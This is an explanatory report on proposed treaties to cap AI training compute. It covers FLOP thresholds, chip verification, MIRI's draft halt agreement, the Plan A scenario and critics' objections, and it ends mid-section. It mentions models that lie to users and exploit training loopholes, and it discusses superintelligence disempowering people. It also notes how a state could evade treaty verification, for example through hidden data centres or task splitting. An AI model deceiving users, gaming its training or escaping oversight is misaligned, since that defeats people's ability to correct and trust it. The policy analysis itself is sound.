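# Treaties to limit AI computing power: can they be verified, and are they the right way to restrain frontier AI?

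## What a compute treaty would limit, and why it would count chips

A compute treaty is an international agreement that would restrain the most capable AI systems by limiting or monitoring the computing power, or compute, used to build them. In practice, it would set rules for how many specialised chips an operator may run together, how long it may run them, and who may inspect them. Supporters think rival governments could verify each other's compliance. Doubters answer that the checks would fail, that the limit would become outdated as methods improve, or that the United States and China would never comply with such a deal. No compute treaty exists, although the two countries have opened a dialogue on advanced AI.

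### From chips to a trained model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Developers first pre-train a neural network by running an enormous body of text through it and adjusting its weights, billions of internal numbers that start out random, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. In post-training, they train it further on worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers, so that it becomes an assistant that follows instructions. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

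All of this is arithmetic on chips. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is a total, in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or a cluster is a rate, in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The formula behind every compute rule is short:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

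Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they deliver only a share of their rated speed, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. An auditor can also estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training an ordinary dense network takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion fragments also needs about 10^26 FLOP. A developer therefore knows roughly how much computation a run will take before it starts.

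The time a set of chips needs to reach a FLOP limit depends on the assumed number format and utilisation. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers have drafted their own treaty text, calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The simple formula gives that figure only if every chip runs at its full rated speed in 16-bit precision, or at about half its rated speed in the less precise 8-bit format, where an H100 is roughly twice as fast. At 40% utilisation and 16 bits, the same run would take almost five years. A treaty would therefore have to specify which number format it counts. An early draft, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, counted 32-bit operations, which are more precise than those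 used for the H100's usual rating. MIRI concedes that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities.

### Why compute and not something else

Besides compute, a developer needs data and algorithms (the methods by which a network learns), both of which can be sent as files. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, unlike hardware. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI at about human level in all areas.) He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce and hard to produce, but adds that chips can have built-in locks that let them run only approved software.

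The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, gave five reasons to focus on compute in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Frontier training needs compute, in amounts that have doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters are bulky enough for outsiders to notice. Governments can withhold chips, unlike ideas. Computing operations can be counted. And few companies can make the chips. By the board's figure, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A regime that counts new chips could therefore start at a handful of factories.

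That makes compute relatively easy to govern, but it doesn't make it a good measure of danger. Aguirre himself calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but says that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when containing it may already be impossible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the failures that nobody thought to test for.

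However, compute is only loosely linked to capability. With better data or algorithms, a smaller training run can produce a stronger model than a larger run. Researchers also understand the returns to pre-training compute much better than the returns to post-training or inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws on frontier AI largely assume that bigger pre-training runs drive progress, just as companies were turning to inference-time reasoning, in which a model works longer on each answer. A limit on training FLOP does not count the compute used for that reasoning. The argument for limiting compute therefore rests on governments' ability to measure it early and from outside, and only weakly on how accurately it indicates risk.

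### What the rule could say

A treaty that limits compute could ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP. Or it could license them, requiring an authority to approve each one first, perhaps on condition of security measures or outside audits. Several proposals do both, banning the largest runs and licensing or monitoring a band of smaller ones.

A cap on cluster size limits FLOP per second rather than total FLOP. It restricts how many chips one operator may connect, or the bandwidth of the links between them, whether or not the operator is training anything. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) accordingly distinguishes unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. Outsiders may be able to spot an oversized data centre by its building and power supply, but an oversized training run can take place inside a legal data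 centre, and proving it requires knowing what the chips did over days or weeks. Wasil and colleagues think even on-site inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs.

Neither rule can replace the other. A small cluster will exceed any limit on total computation if it runs long enough, as the 730-day example shows. A developer could also evade a limit on single chips or clusters by dividing a large run into pieces that each stay within it, which Al Ramiah and colleagues call task splitting.

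A treaty could also simply impose a duty to declare. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's version, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company that supplies the chips verifies the notice before granting access. This duty forbids nothing by itself, but a ban or a licence is hard to apply if states don't report where their chips are. Most treaty proposals include some duty of this kind. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add production quotas and export controls further up the supply chain, which take effect before any data centre exists.

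### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements and found that only four specify a compute threshold. One is the MIRI text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which aims to halt work towards AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The others are the pause-button paper, Aguirre's essay, and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table also includes Miotti's 2023 draft. The table's last column applies the formula above, again for 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation.

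| Proposal | Training banned above | Lighter rule below the ban | Limit on speed or cluster size | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | Safeguards from 10^21 FLOP | None | About 7 hours |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites | About 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 FLOP | None specified | None specified | About 3 days |
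| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | About 290 days |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting from 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second, for running models | About 290 days |

Two entries need a caveat. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of the ceilings cited in regulatory proposals, one that would trigger "higher scrutiny". It is Koopmanschap and Barten who read it as an outright ban, but Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and presumably knows the intended meaning. Aguirre's speed limit governs how fast a model may run when it produces answers, not how many chips someone may connect.

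The highest proposed ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, as MIRI says, so these numbers are judgments about how much margin to leave and how far to rely on other controls. Scher and colleagues set their threshold a little below the compute used for existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre intends his cap as a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence and leaves powerful systems short of that to liability law and licensing. Miotti's figure rose a thousandfold between 2023 and 2025, but the two versions are hard to compare directly because the later plan adds a speed limit and a licence tier.

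Thresholds of this sort already exist in law, but they trigger duties rather than bans. The EU AI Act places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning. A Biden administration executive order, no longer in force, used thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for models and 10^20 FLOP per second for data centres, which triggered reporting obligations according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. A training run that one treaty proposal would forbid at 10^25 FLOP could therefore be legal in the EU, subject to extra requirements. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, so a ban at that level would affect well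 more than a few leading laboratories.

A reader of MIRI's post objected that officials may dismiss a limit of 10^24 FLOP because it is far below what current regulators treat as frontier AI. The same reader suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility. MIRI's side agreed and said its own analysis had focused on safety. A negotiator would still have to close a gap of one or two orders of magnitude between MIRI's limit and the regulators' thresholds.

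### The three tasks of verification

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping to the agreement (enforcement is the response when it isn't). To verify a compute treaty, inspectors have to track new chips from the factory to the data centre, check what declared chips are doing, and find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues set out these three tasks, and Koopmanschap and Barten turned them into a test for other proposals.

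The tasks depend on one another. If tracking works, no new chips leak out, and the search for hidden ones is needed only once, when the treaty begins. But that search is hard to avoid, because a great many chips have already left the factory. Aguirre suggests that verifying a limit would require the cooperation of only a handful of large companies because the supply chain is so narrow, but this may hold only for future production. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so the old stock would still matter even if new chips soon dwarfed it. This seems right, since 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents can perform 10^26 FLOP in a month, however many newer chips are monitored elsewhere.

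If inspectors can't tell permitted work from forbidden work at a declared site, the parties can shut the site down, and if they can't track new chips, the parties can stop the factories. Both steps would be drastic and expensive, and neither helps with a site whose location is unknown. Yet in Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, the eight proposals give more attention to declared sites than to the other two tasks, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. The tally lists two of them, Aguirre's essay and the pause-button paper, as having no method for finding hidden capacity. That is slightly unfair to the pause-button paper, in which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention satellite and energy monitoring in passing. The tally covers only technical means, not how the United States and China would satisfy themselves about each other's domestic enforcement.

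### From the 2023 draft to the verification reports

The compute limit was proposed before most of the means of checking it. Miotti wrote the 2023 draft with Akash Wasil, borrowing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft capped compute and also banned human-level AI, regardless of the compute used. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips. They would also meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which Miotti and Wasil expected to fall as algorithms improved. The draft contained little on verification, and only committed the parties to negotiate in good faith about a protocol for outside evaluators and about an agency to enforce the treaty.

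In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit published a scheme for verifying rules on large training runs by monitoring compute, and later proposals still draw on it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues took up the broader question of what states could detect, and with whose permission, in a survey of ten methods. Five need little or no consent from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require inspectors to have access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, require rules about hardware design. The paper also describes a way to evade each method. A data centre could be built underground, for example, or pump its heat into a large body of water. Wasil and colleagues called the survey an initial step and didn't claim that it was systematic.

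In November 2024 Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI followed with a much longer catalogue of verification methods, from which Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their pause-button mechanisms. In July 2025 one report, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, arranged verification in six layers, and another, by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covered much the same ground. By then many methods had been proposed, but specialists disagreed widely about whether the most ambitious would work. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported estimates for verification built into the chips themselves that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

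## The case for an international agreement to halt frontier training

Supporters of a halt want governments to stop the largest training runs before anyone builds superintelligence, and to allow them again only when researchers know how to control it. The most detailed plan is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025. It would halt frontier training until that problem is solved, which could take decades.

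### From loss of control to a joint halt

The argument begins with the fact that developers train AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training sets billions of weights, and engineers can neither read from them why a model made a choice nor adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts human understanding of what happens inside these models at perhaps 3%, according to a June 2026 article in Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI. The models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and developers have not managed to stop them from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their training tasks. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on track to solve the much harder problem of giving safe goals to a system far cleverer than themselves. Such a system might disempower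 people deliberately, to keep them from building a rival to it, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The hardest problems may appear only in systems already too capable to stop, so developers could not learn from their mistakes.

Competition makes it hard for any one developer to hold back, because a rival would take the lead. Some executives who publicly fear superintelligence are building it anyway, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country. The United States and China would have to lead it,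 because most frontier developers work there and few other states could hold out against both.

Neither government would trust the other to comply, so each would need a way to check. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the plan, compared this with the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. He also pointed out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders too. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat.

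The case for a halt assumes that the risk of losing control of AI is substantial and that nothing less drastic would reduce it enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend the first assumption and rely partly on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are judgments, and most respondents put the chance below 10%. Scher and colleagues answer that even 10% would be unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for instance, against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good argument for drastic action, but it doesn't show that the action should be a halt, which has drawbacks of its own and might fail.

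The second premise is harder to establish. If AI systems could do the research needed to align their successors (give them safe goals), a short pause might be enough, and Anthropic has a team working on this. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. They also doubt that societies could simply build better defences, since some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may stay cheap and very hard to stop. They claim only that nobody should be very confident in automated alignment research, not that they have proved it will fail. Someone who is fairly confident in it can accept the rest of the argument and still reject a halt lasting decades.

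The point about cheating is also in tension with the same authors' warning that whoever builds an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled military and economic power. A government that trusts its own researchers to get alignment right therefore has a strong reason to cheat. Fear of misalignment would not deter it, so verification would have to.

### Who would govern, and what they would forbid

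The agreement would put the United States and China in charge as the only initial members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. Either could veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states would join with much less say. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, could take part through a side arrangement, much as it admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

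Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so while China and the United States are its only members, each could veto inspections on its own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services, and by sharing everything the agency learns with both.

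Under the agreement, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those weights, but they could try to stop anyone from greatly improving the models.

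A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to disclose its code, training data and estimated compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques from an approved list. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The agency could exempt some uses, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP.

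### Why the cluster line is so low

A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce on unmonitored chips, so the agreement also restricts how many chips may go unmonitored. Any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many university and start-up clusters. The threshold is set this low to make a forbidden run slow on the largest unmonitored cluster. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

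Scher and colleagues make a less reassuring assumption, 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, and get two years. Their figure better fits a determined evader. The agreement counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format actually used, whichever total is higher, so a developer who switched to 8-bit would compute faster but also reach the agreement's limit sooner. The table gives times on their assumptions and their view of how easily governments could find clusters of each size. The column for 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit, is calculated the same way.

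| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Ease of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Hard |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Below this size, possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |

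If the monitoring threshold were 1,000 chips, an unmonitored operator could finish a forbidden training run in under two weeks. Even with a threshold of 16 chips, an operator could take an existing model to the post-training limit in about ten weeks without inspectors seeing the chips. The threshold therefore helps enforce the ban on large new models much better than the limit on improving existing ones, and a small group would probably start with an existing model whose weights are published.

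A lower threshold would help with this, but it would cover more privately owned hardware, and small clusters are the hardest to find. The version Scher presented in August 2025 set the threshold at eight H100-equivalents, and the agency could return to that number. To stop operators from linking several small clusters, the agreement counts chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are.

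States would have 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold, bring it into a declared facility and register its chips by type, number, location and, where possible, serial number. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. A broken chip would stay on the register until the agency had certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic by the proposal's own schedule. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents and reach those above 1,000 by the tenth, but the search for clusters of 16 to 100 would continue for two years.

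### Research, outsiders and violators

Because better methods can yield stronger models within any compute limit, the agreement would restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training methods that could be used outside monitored sites, on more efficient AI chips, and on new ways to make AI chips. An office within the agency would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid.

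The ban on AI research is probably the part of the plan that most people find hardest to accept, and Scher calls it "only a little crazy". His main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person thought of it. American courts never settled whether that is constitutional. The leading case concerned a 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped it before it reached the Supreme Court. Inspectors would check compliance with the research ban through interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblowers, and Scher counts these checks among the plan's weak points.

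By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. Companies in those states could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though the coalition could cut off this access too. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips and pressure from both powers would persuade nearly every state to join.

A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the government give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would let any member sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities in another country, whether or not that country had joined. The attacker would have to announce its targets and its conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not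 to retaliate. The proposal cites as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. Neither was aimed at a nuclear-armed state, so they don't show whether such a threat would be credible against one.

A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but in that time it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could face attack if it began working towards superintelligence.

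### What would stay legal

People could keep using the AI models that exist when the agreement takes effect, and companies could still train small models and develop specialised systems for fields such as drug discovery or climate modelling. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as the agency could track them. Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed instead. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips survive, a government that expels the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do more than 10^24 FLOP of training the same day. The researchers accepted this risk to preserve the benefits of today's AI and to make the agreement more acceptable.

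This leniency depends on existing models being fairly safe. In August 2025 Scher said that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, and that the line would have to be drawn elsewhere if someone had. In April 2026, as Miotti recounts in Persuasion, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The agreement would let companies keep running whatever models existed on the day it took effect, and those would now include stronger ones than its drafters had in mind, though skill at cyberattacks is not the same as skill at building superintelligence. The drafters say that checking whether anyone is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

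### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They think neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and they expect this to change only if leaders come to share their view of the danger. Miotti likewise sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". He is somewhat encouraged by the range of people who called for a prohibition on superintelligence in late 2025, among them Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

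The technical doubts are just as serious. Scher and colleagues say that research on checking what chips are doing is at an early stage, and think that secure monitoring built into the chips could take another two to five years. Until then, the agreement would depend on inspectors at the sites, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Even with every measure in place, a member state might run a secret project. They foresee that leaders could one day have to choose between accepting that danger and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. They also admit that their plan would give up America's lead in AI and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They respond to the worry about abuse by arguing that the present race could leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence.

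### Two other versions of the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website has its own treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which opens with an admission that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. It differs from the November agreement mainly in who holds power. The limits on FLOP and cluster speed are practically identical, and many clauses match almost word for word.

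| | November 2025 agreement | Draft published with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Most council decisions | Consensus | Majority, if consensus fails |
| Challenge inspections | Both powers must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing | 30 days without a reply counts as approval, but the agency can extend the period |
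| Information about declared runs | The agency shares it with both powers | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation |

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a suspect could not veto its own inspection, since eight votes out of fifteen would be enough to send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. For the same reason, it is hard to imagine either government signing it. The November version has somewhat less reach, in exchange for a council that the two powers might join. That seems the more realistic choice, though it leaves much more to their intelligence services.

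*A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and colleagues, would ban fewer training runs than MIRI's proposal and rely more on licensing. It sets its ban at 10^27 FLOP and requires licences from 10^25, so a model like DeepSeek-R1 would not need a licence, whereas MIRI would forbid a new run of that size. The *Narrow Path* speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second equals the rated speed of about 10,000 H100s, roughly 600 times MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters. Both plans use a speed limit so that reaching the banned total would take a long time. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the *Narrow Path* limit would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but would pass MIRI's 10^24 threshold in three days.

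The two plans differ on whether a regulator can tell a safe large run from a dangerous one. Licensing runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP makes sense only if somebody can judge the applications. Scher and colleagues think nobody can, because no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and regulators know no better than developers how to align a very advanced model.

### Why supporters don't want to wait

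Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver can't see the edge but knows it is getting closer, so he should brake. This argument alone would have justified stopping at almost any point in the past decade, but the record of existing models provides a definite place to stop. MIRI set its limit slightly below the compute used to train strong models from mid-2025 because models of that size had not proved catastrophic, and its researchers had no such evidence about larger ones.

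Delay would also make the agreement harder to carry out. Factories keep making more chips that inspectors would later have to find, and a government that expects inspections in a year has time to hide some. If AI systems take over most AI research, inspectors could no longer enforce the research ban by keeping track of a few thousand people. They would have to find out what the models were working on. Miotti, in Persuasion, fears that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and could eventually put superintelligence within reach of terrorist groups. But verification tools are still immature, so a government that signed early would have to accept more intrusive inspections and more idle chips than one that signed later. Supporters would rather accept those terms than risk waiting until verification is impossible.

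The proposals differ on whether to begin with something smaller. The If Anyone Builds It draft comes with advice against first steps that merely keep open the option of a later halt, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route as one possibility, not a recommendation. Washington and Beijing would start with a joint declaration and some information sharing, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of major training runs, and then negotiate limits while testing ways to verify them. The ban on large training runs would take effect only in the fourth stage, and the sketch includes no timetable for reaching it.

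## The case against relying on a treaty

Even if inspectors could count every chip and check every training run, a compute treaty would still have opponents. Some think it would do harm, while others would welcome it but doubt that governments will ever sign it or keep it. Whether it would do harm depends on what AI would otherwise have brought and who would run the controls, and governments' compliance depends on how they see their interests. Everyone in a 2023 debate that Scott Alexander described in *Pause For Thought* thought AI was dangerous, but they still disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help.

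Much of the detailed criticism from 2026 concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly audit the world's data centres, control the supply of chips and share research. Companies would keep improving their models under a ceiling that rises over time, and each government could disable the other's chips. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is milder than MIRI's halt, so many objections to it apply even more strongly to MIRI's agreement.

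### Forgone benefits and weak evidence

*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) lists coding, drug discovery, materials science, mathematics and robotics among the uses of the technology that a treaty would constrain. Critics weigh these benefits against a danger they see little evidence for. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing frontier development. The Internet Governance Project replied in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that three years after an open letter called for a pause, "humans are still around" and unemployment is only 4.3%. Emrys Schoemaker objects in *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) that the case for radical action often rests on a single, contestable forecast.

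The unemployment rate is relevant to predictions of mass job losses, not loss of control, and the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built. But a reader who puts the burden of proof on the regulator can reasonably find the case for a halt unproven. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote of Plan A, "It all seems so implausible to me that I'm not sure where to start." He doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and he says people on each side of that question can hardly believe the other side is serious. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but he accepts that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

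Delay could also make AI less safe. Séb Krier, who works at an AI laboratory and once worked for the UK government, argues that people come to understand a technology by developing it. He thinks "we would be in a far worse place" if developers had paused at GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) sets out his criticisms and answers them one by one. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* predicted that alignment research would stall during a pause, and that plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

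Plan A agrees that pausing at GPT-2 would have been a mistake. It would let developers continue until AI is at about the limit of what people can control, and it says this slowdown would give researchers ten extra years to experiment. The objection is more damaging to MIRI's plan, which would stop at models of roughly mid-2025 size. Researchers could still study existing models under that plan, but they couldn't test their theories on more capable ones.

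Alexander, who worked on Plan A, answers the complaint about evidence differently. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), he says nobody expects governments to adopt the plan until the danger is much clearer, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. Until then, supporters would publicise the idea and take cheap, reversible steps. MIRI can't give this answer, because it wants a halt before the danger becomes that clear.

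### The power to switch AI off

A body that could stop AI development anywhere would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Krier argues that the horrors of the past came more often from states than from commerce, and that Plan A "hands to the state the very structures needed for deep repression and control". He points to the plan's taps on data-centre networks and its provision for shutting down 90% of training compute. He also objects that its verification system is meant to catch governments that break the deal, not officials who abuse it. Better verification would make this problem worse, because it would give inspectors more information to misuse.

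*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by a writer using the name thedavidsj, argues that control over the world's compute would pose "a substantial risk of creating a permanent authoritarian society", which could be worse than no future at all. The risk is greater when democracies are already weakening, because leaders could use the controls to stay in power. The writer, who claims a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, accepts some of those controls and identity checks on chip buyers, but thinks the danger grows as the rules get stricter.

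In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn examines how much private use of AI would survive under Plan A. Nearly all inference would run in data centres where governments could read the traffic through optical taps. Companies could promise to keep no record of users' requests, but only on 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. At those limits, the full promise would cover about a millionth of the computing power. Users couldn't avoid the taps by running the latest AI on their own machines, because the plan bans new open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) from 2030.

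Plan A's response is that the US government already has most of this power. A president could take control of an AI company under the Defense Production Act, or block a model with export controls, and the taps would let the public and other governments see what Washington can already see. The government used such power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs recounts in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. But a reader of that response pointed out that using these powers drains a government's political capital, and that the government might lose in court. A reader of 1a3orn's essay added that officials who want someone's conversations with an AI must now demand them from the company as evidence. A tap would remove that step, which seems to me an important safeguard.

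Alexander compares the chip rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register, allow inspections and record their sales, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't produced a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile. He notes that hardly anyone complained when the Trump administration imposed identity and security checks on some chip buyers in January 2026. The comparison works for factories and buyers but not for the taps on inference, because a tap reveals what people asked, while a drug inspector learns who bought the pills.

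Alexander's better argument is that power may concentrate even without a treaty. If one company wins the AI race, it or its government could end up controlling much of the economy. Plan A aims instead for about ten companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. To get there, it would require developers to publish their research methods. Yet Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could ban open weights and drop the publication requirement.

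Thane, a commenter on 1a3orn's essay, thinks this problem is general, because any plan that controls AI and spreads power has a nearly identical version that leaves the power with whoever carries it out, and governments would rationally choose that version. One of Plan A's authors answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing control is much less bad than a single dictator. The same author said the plan would still work without the ban on open weights, though one of the team conceded that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually. Even advocates of governing compute accept part of the objection. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) acknowledges risks to privacy and the economy, as well as risks from centralised power.

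### Mueller's argument about general-purpose computing

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and teaches at Georgia Tech, denies that a treaty could single out AI. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he describes what people call AI as the product of computing devices, networks, digitised data and software, which developed together. He traces the idea of machine learning to the computer science of the 1940s and argues that every problem now blamed on AI arose earlier, with the internet and other forms of computing.

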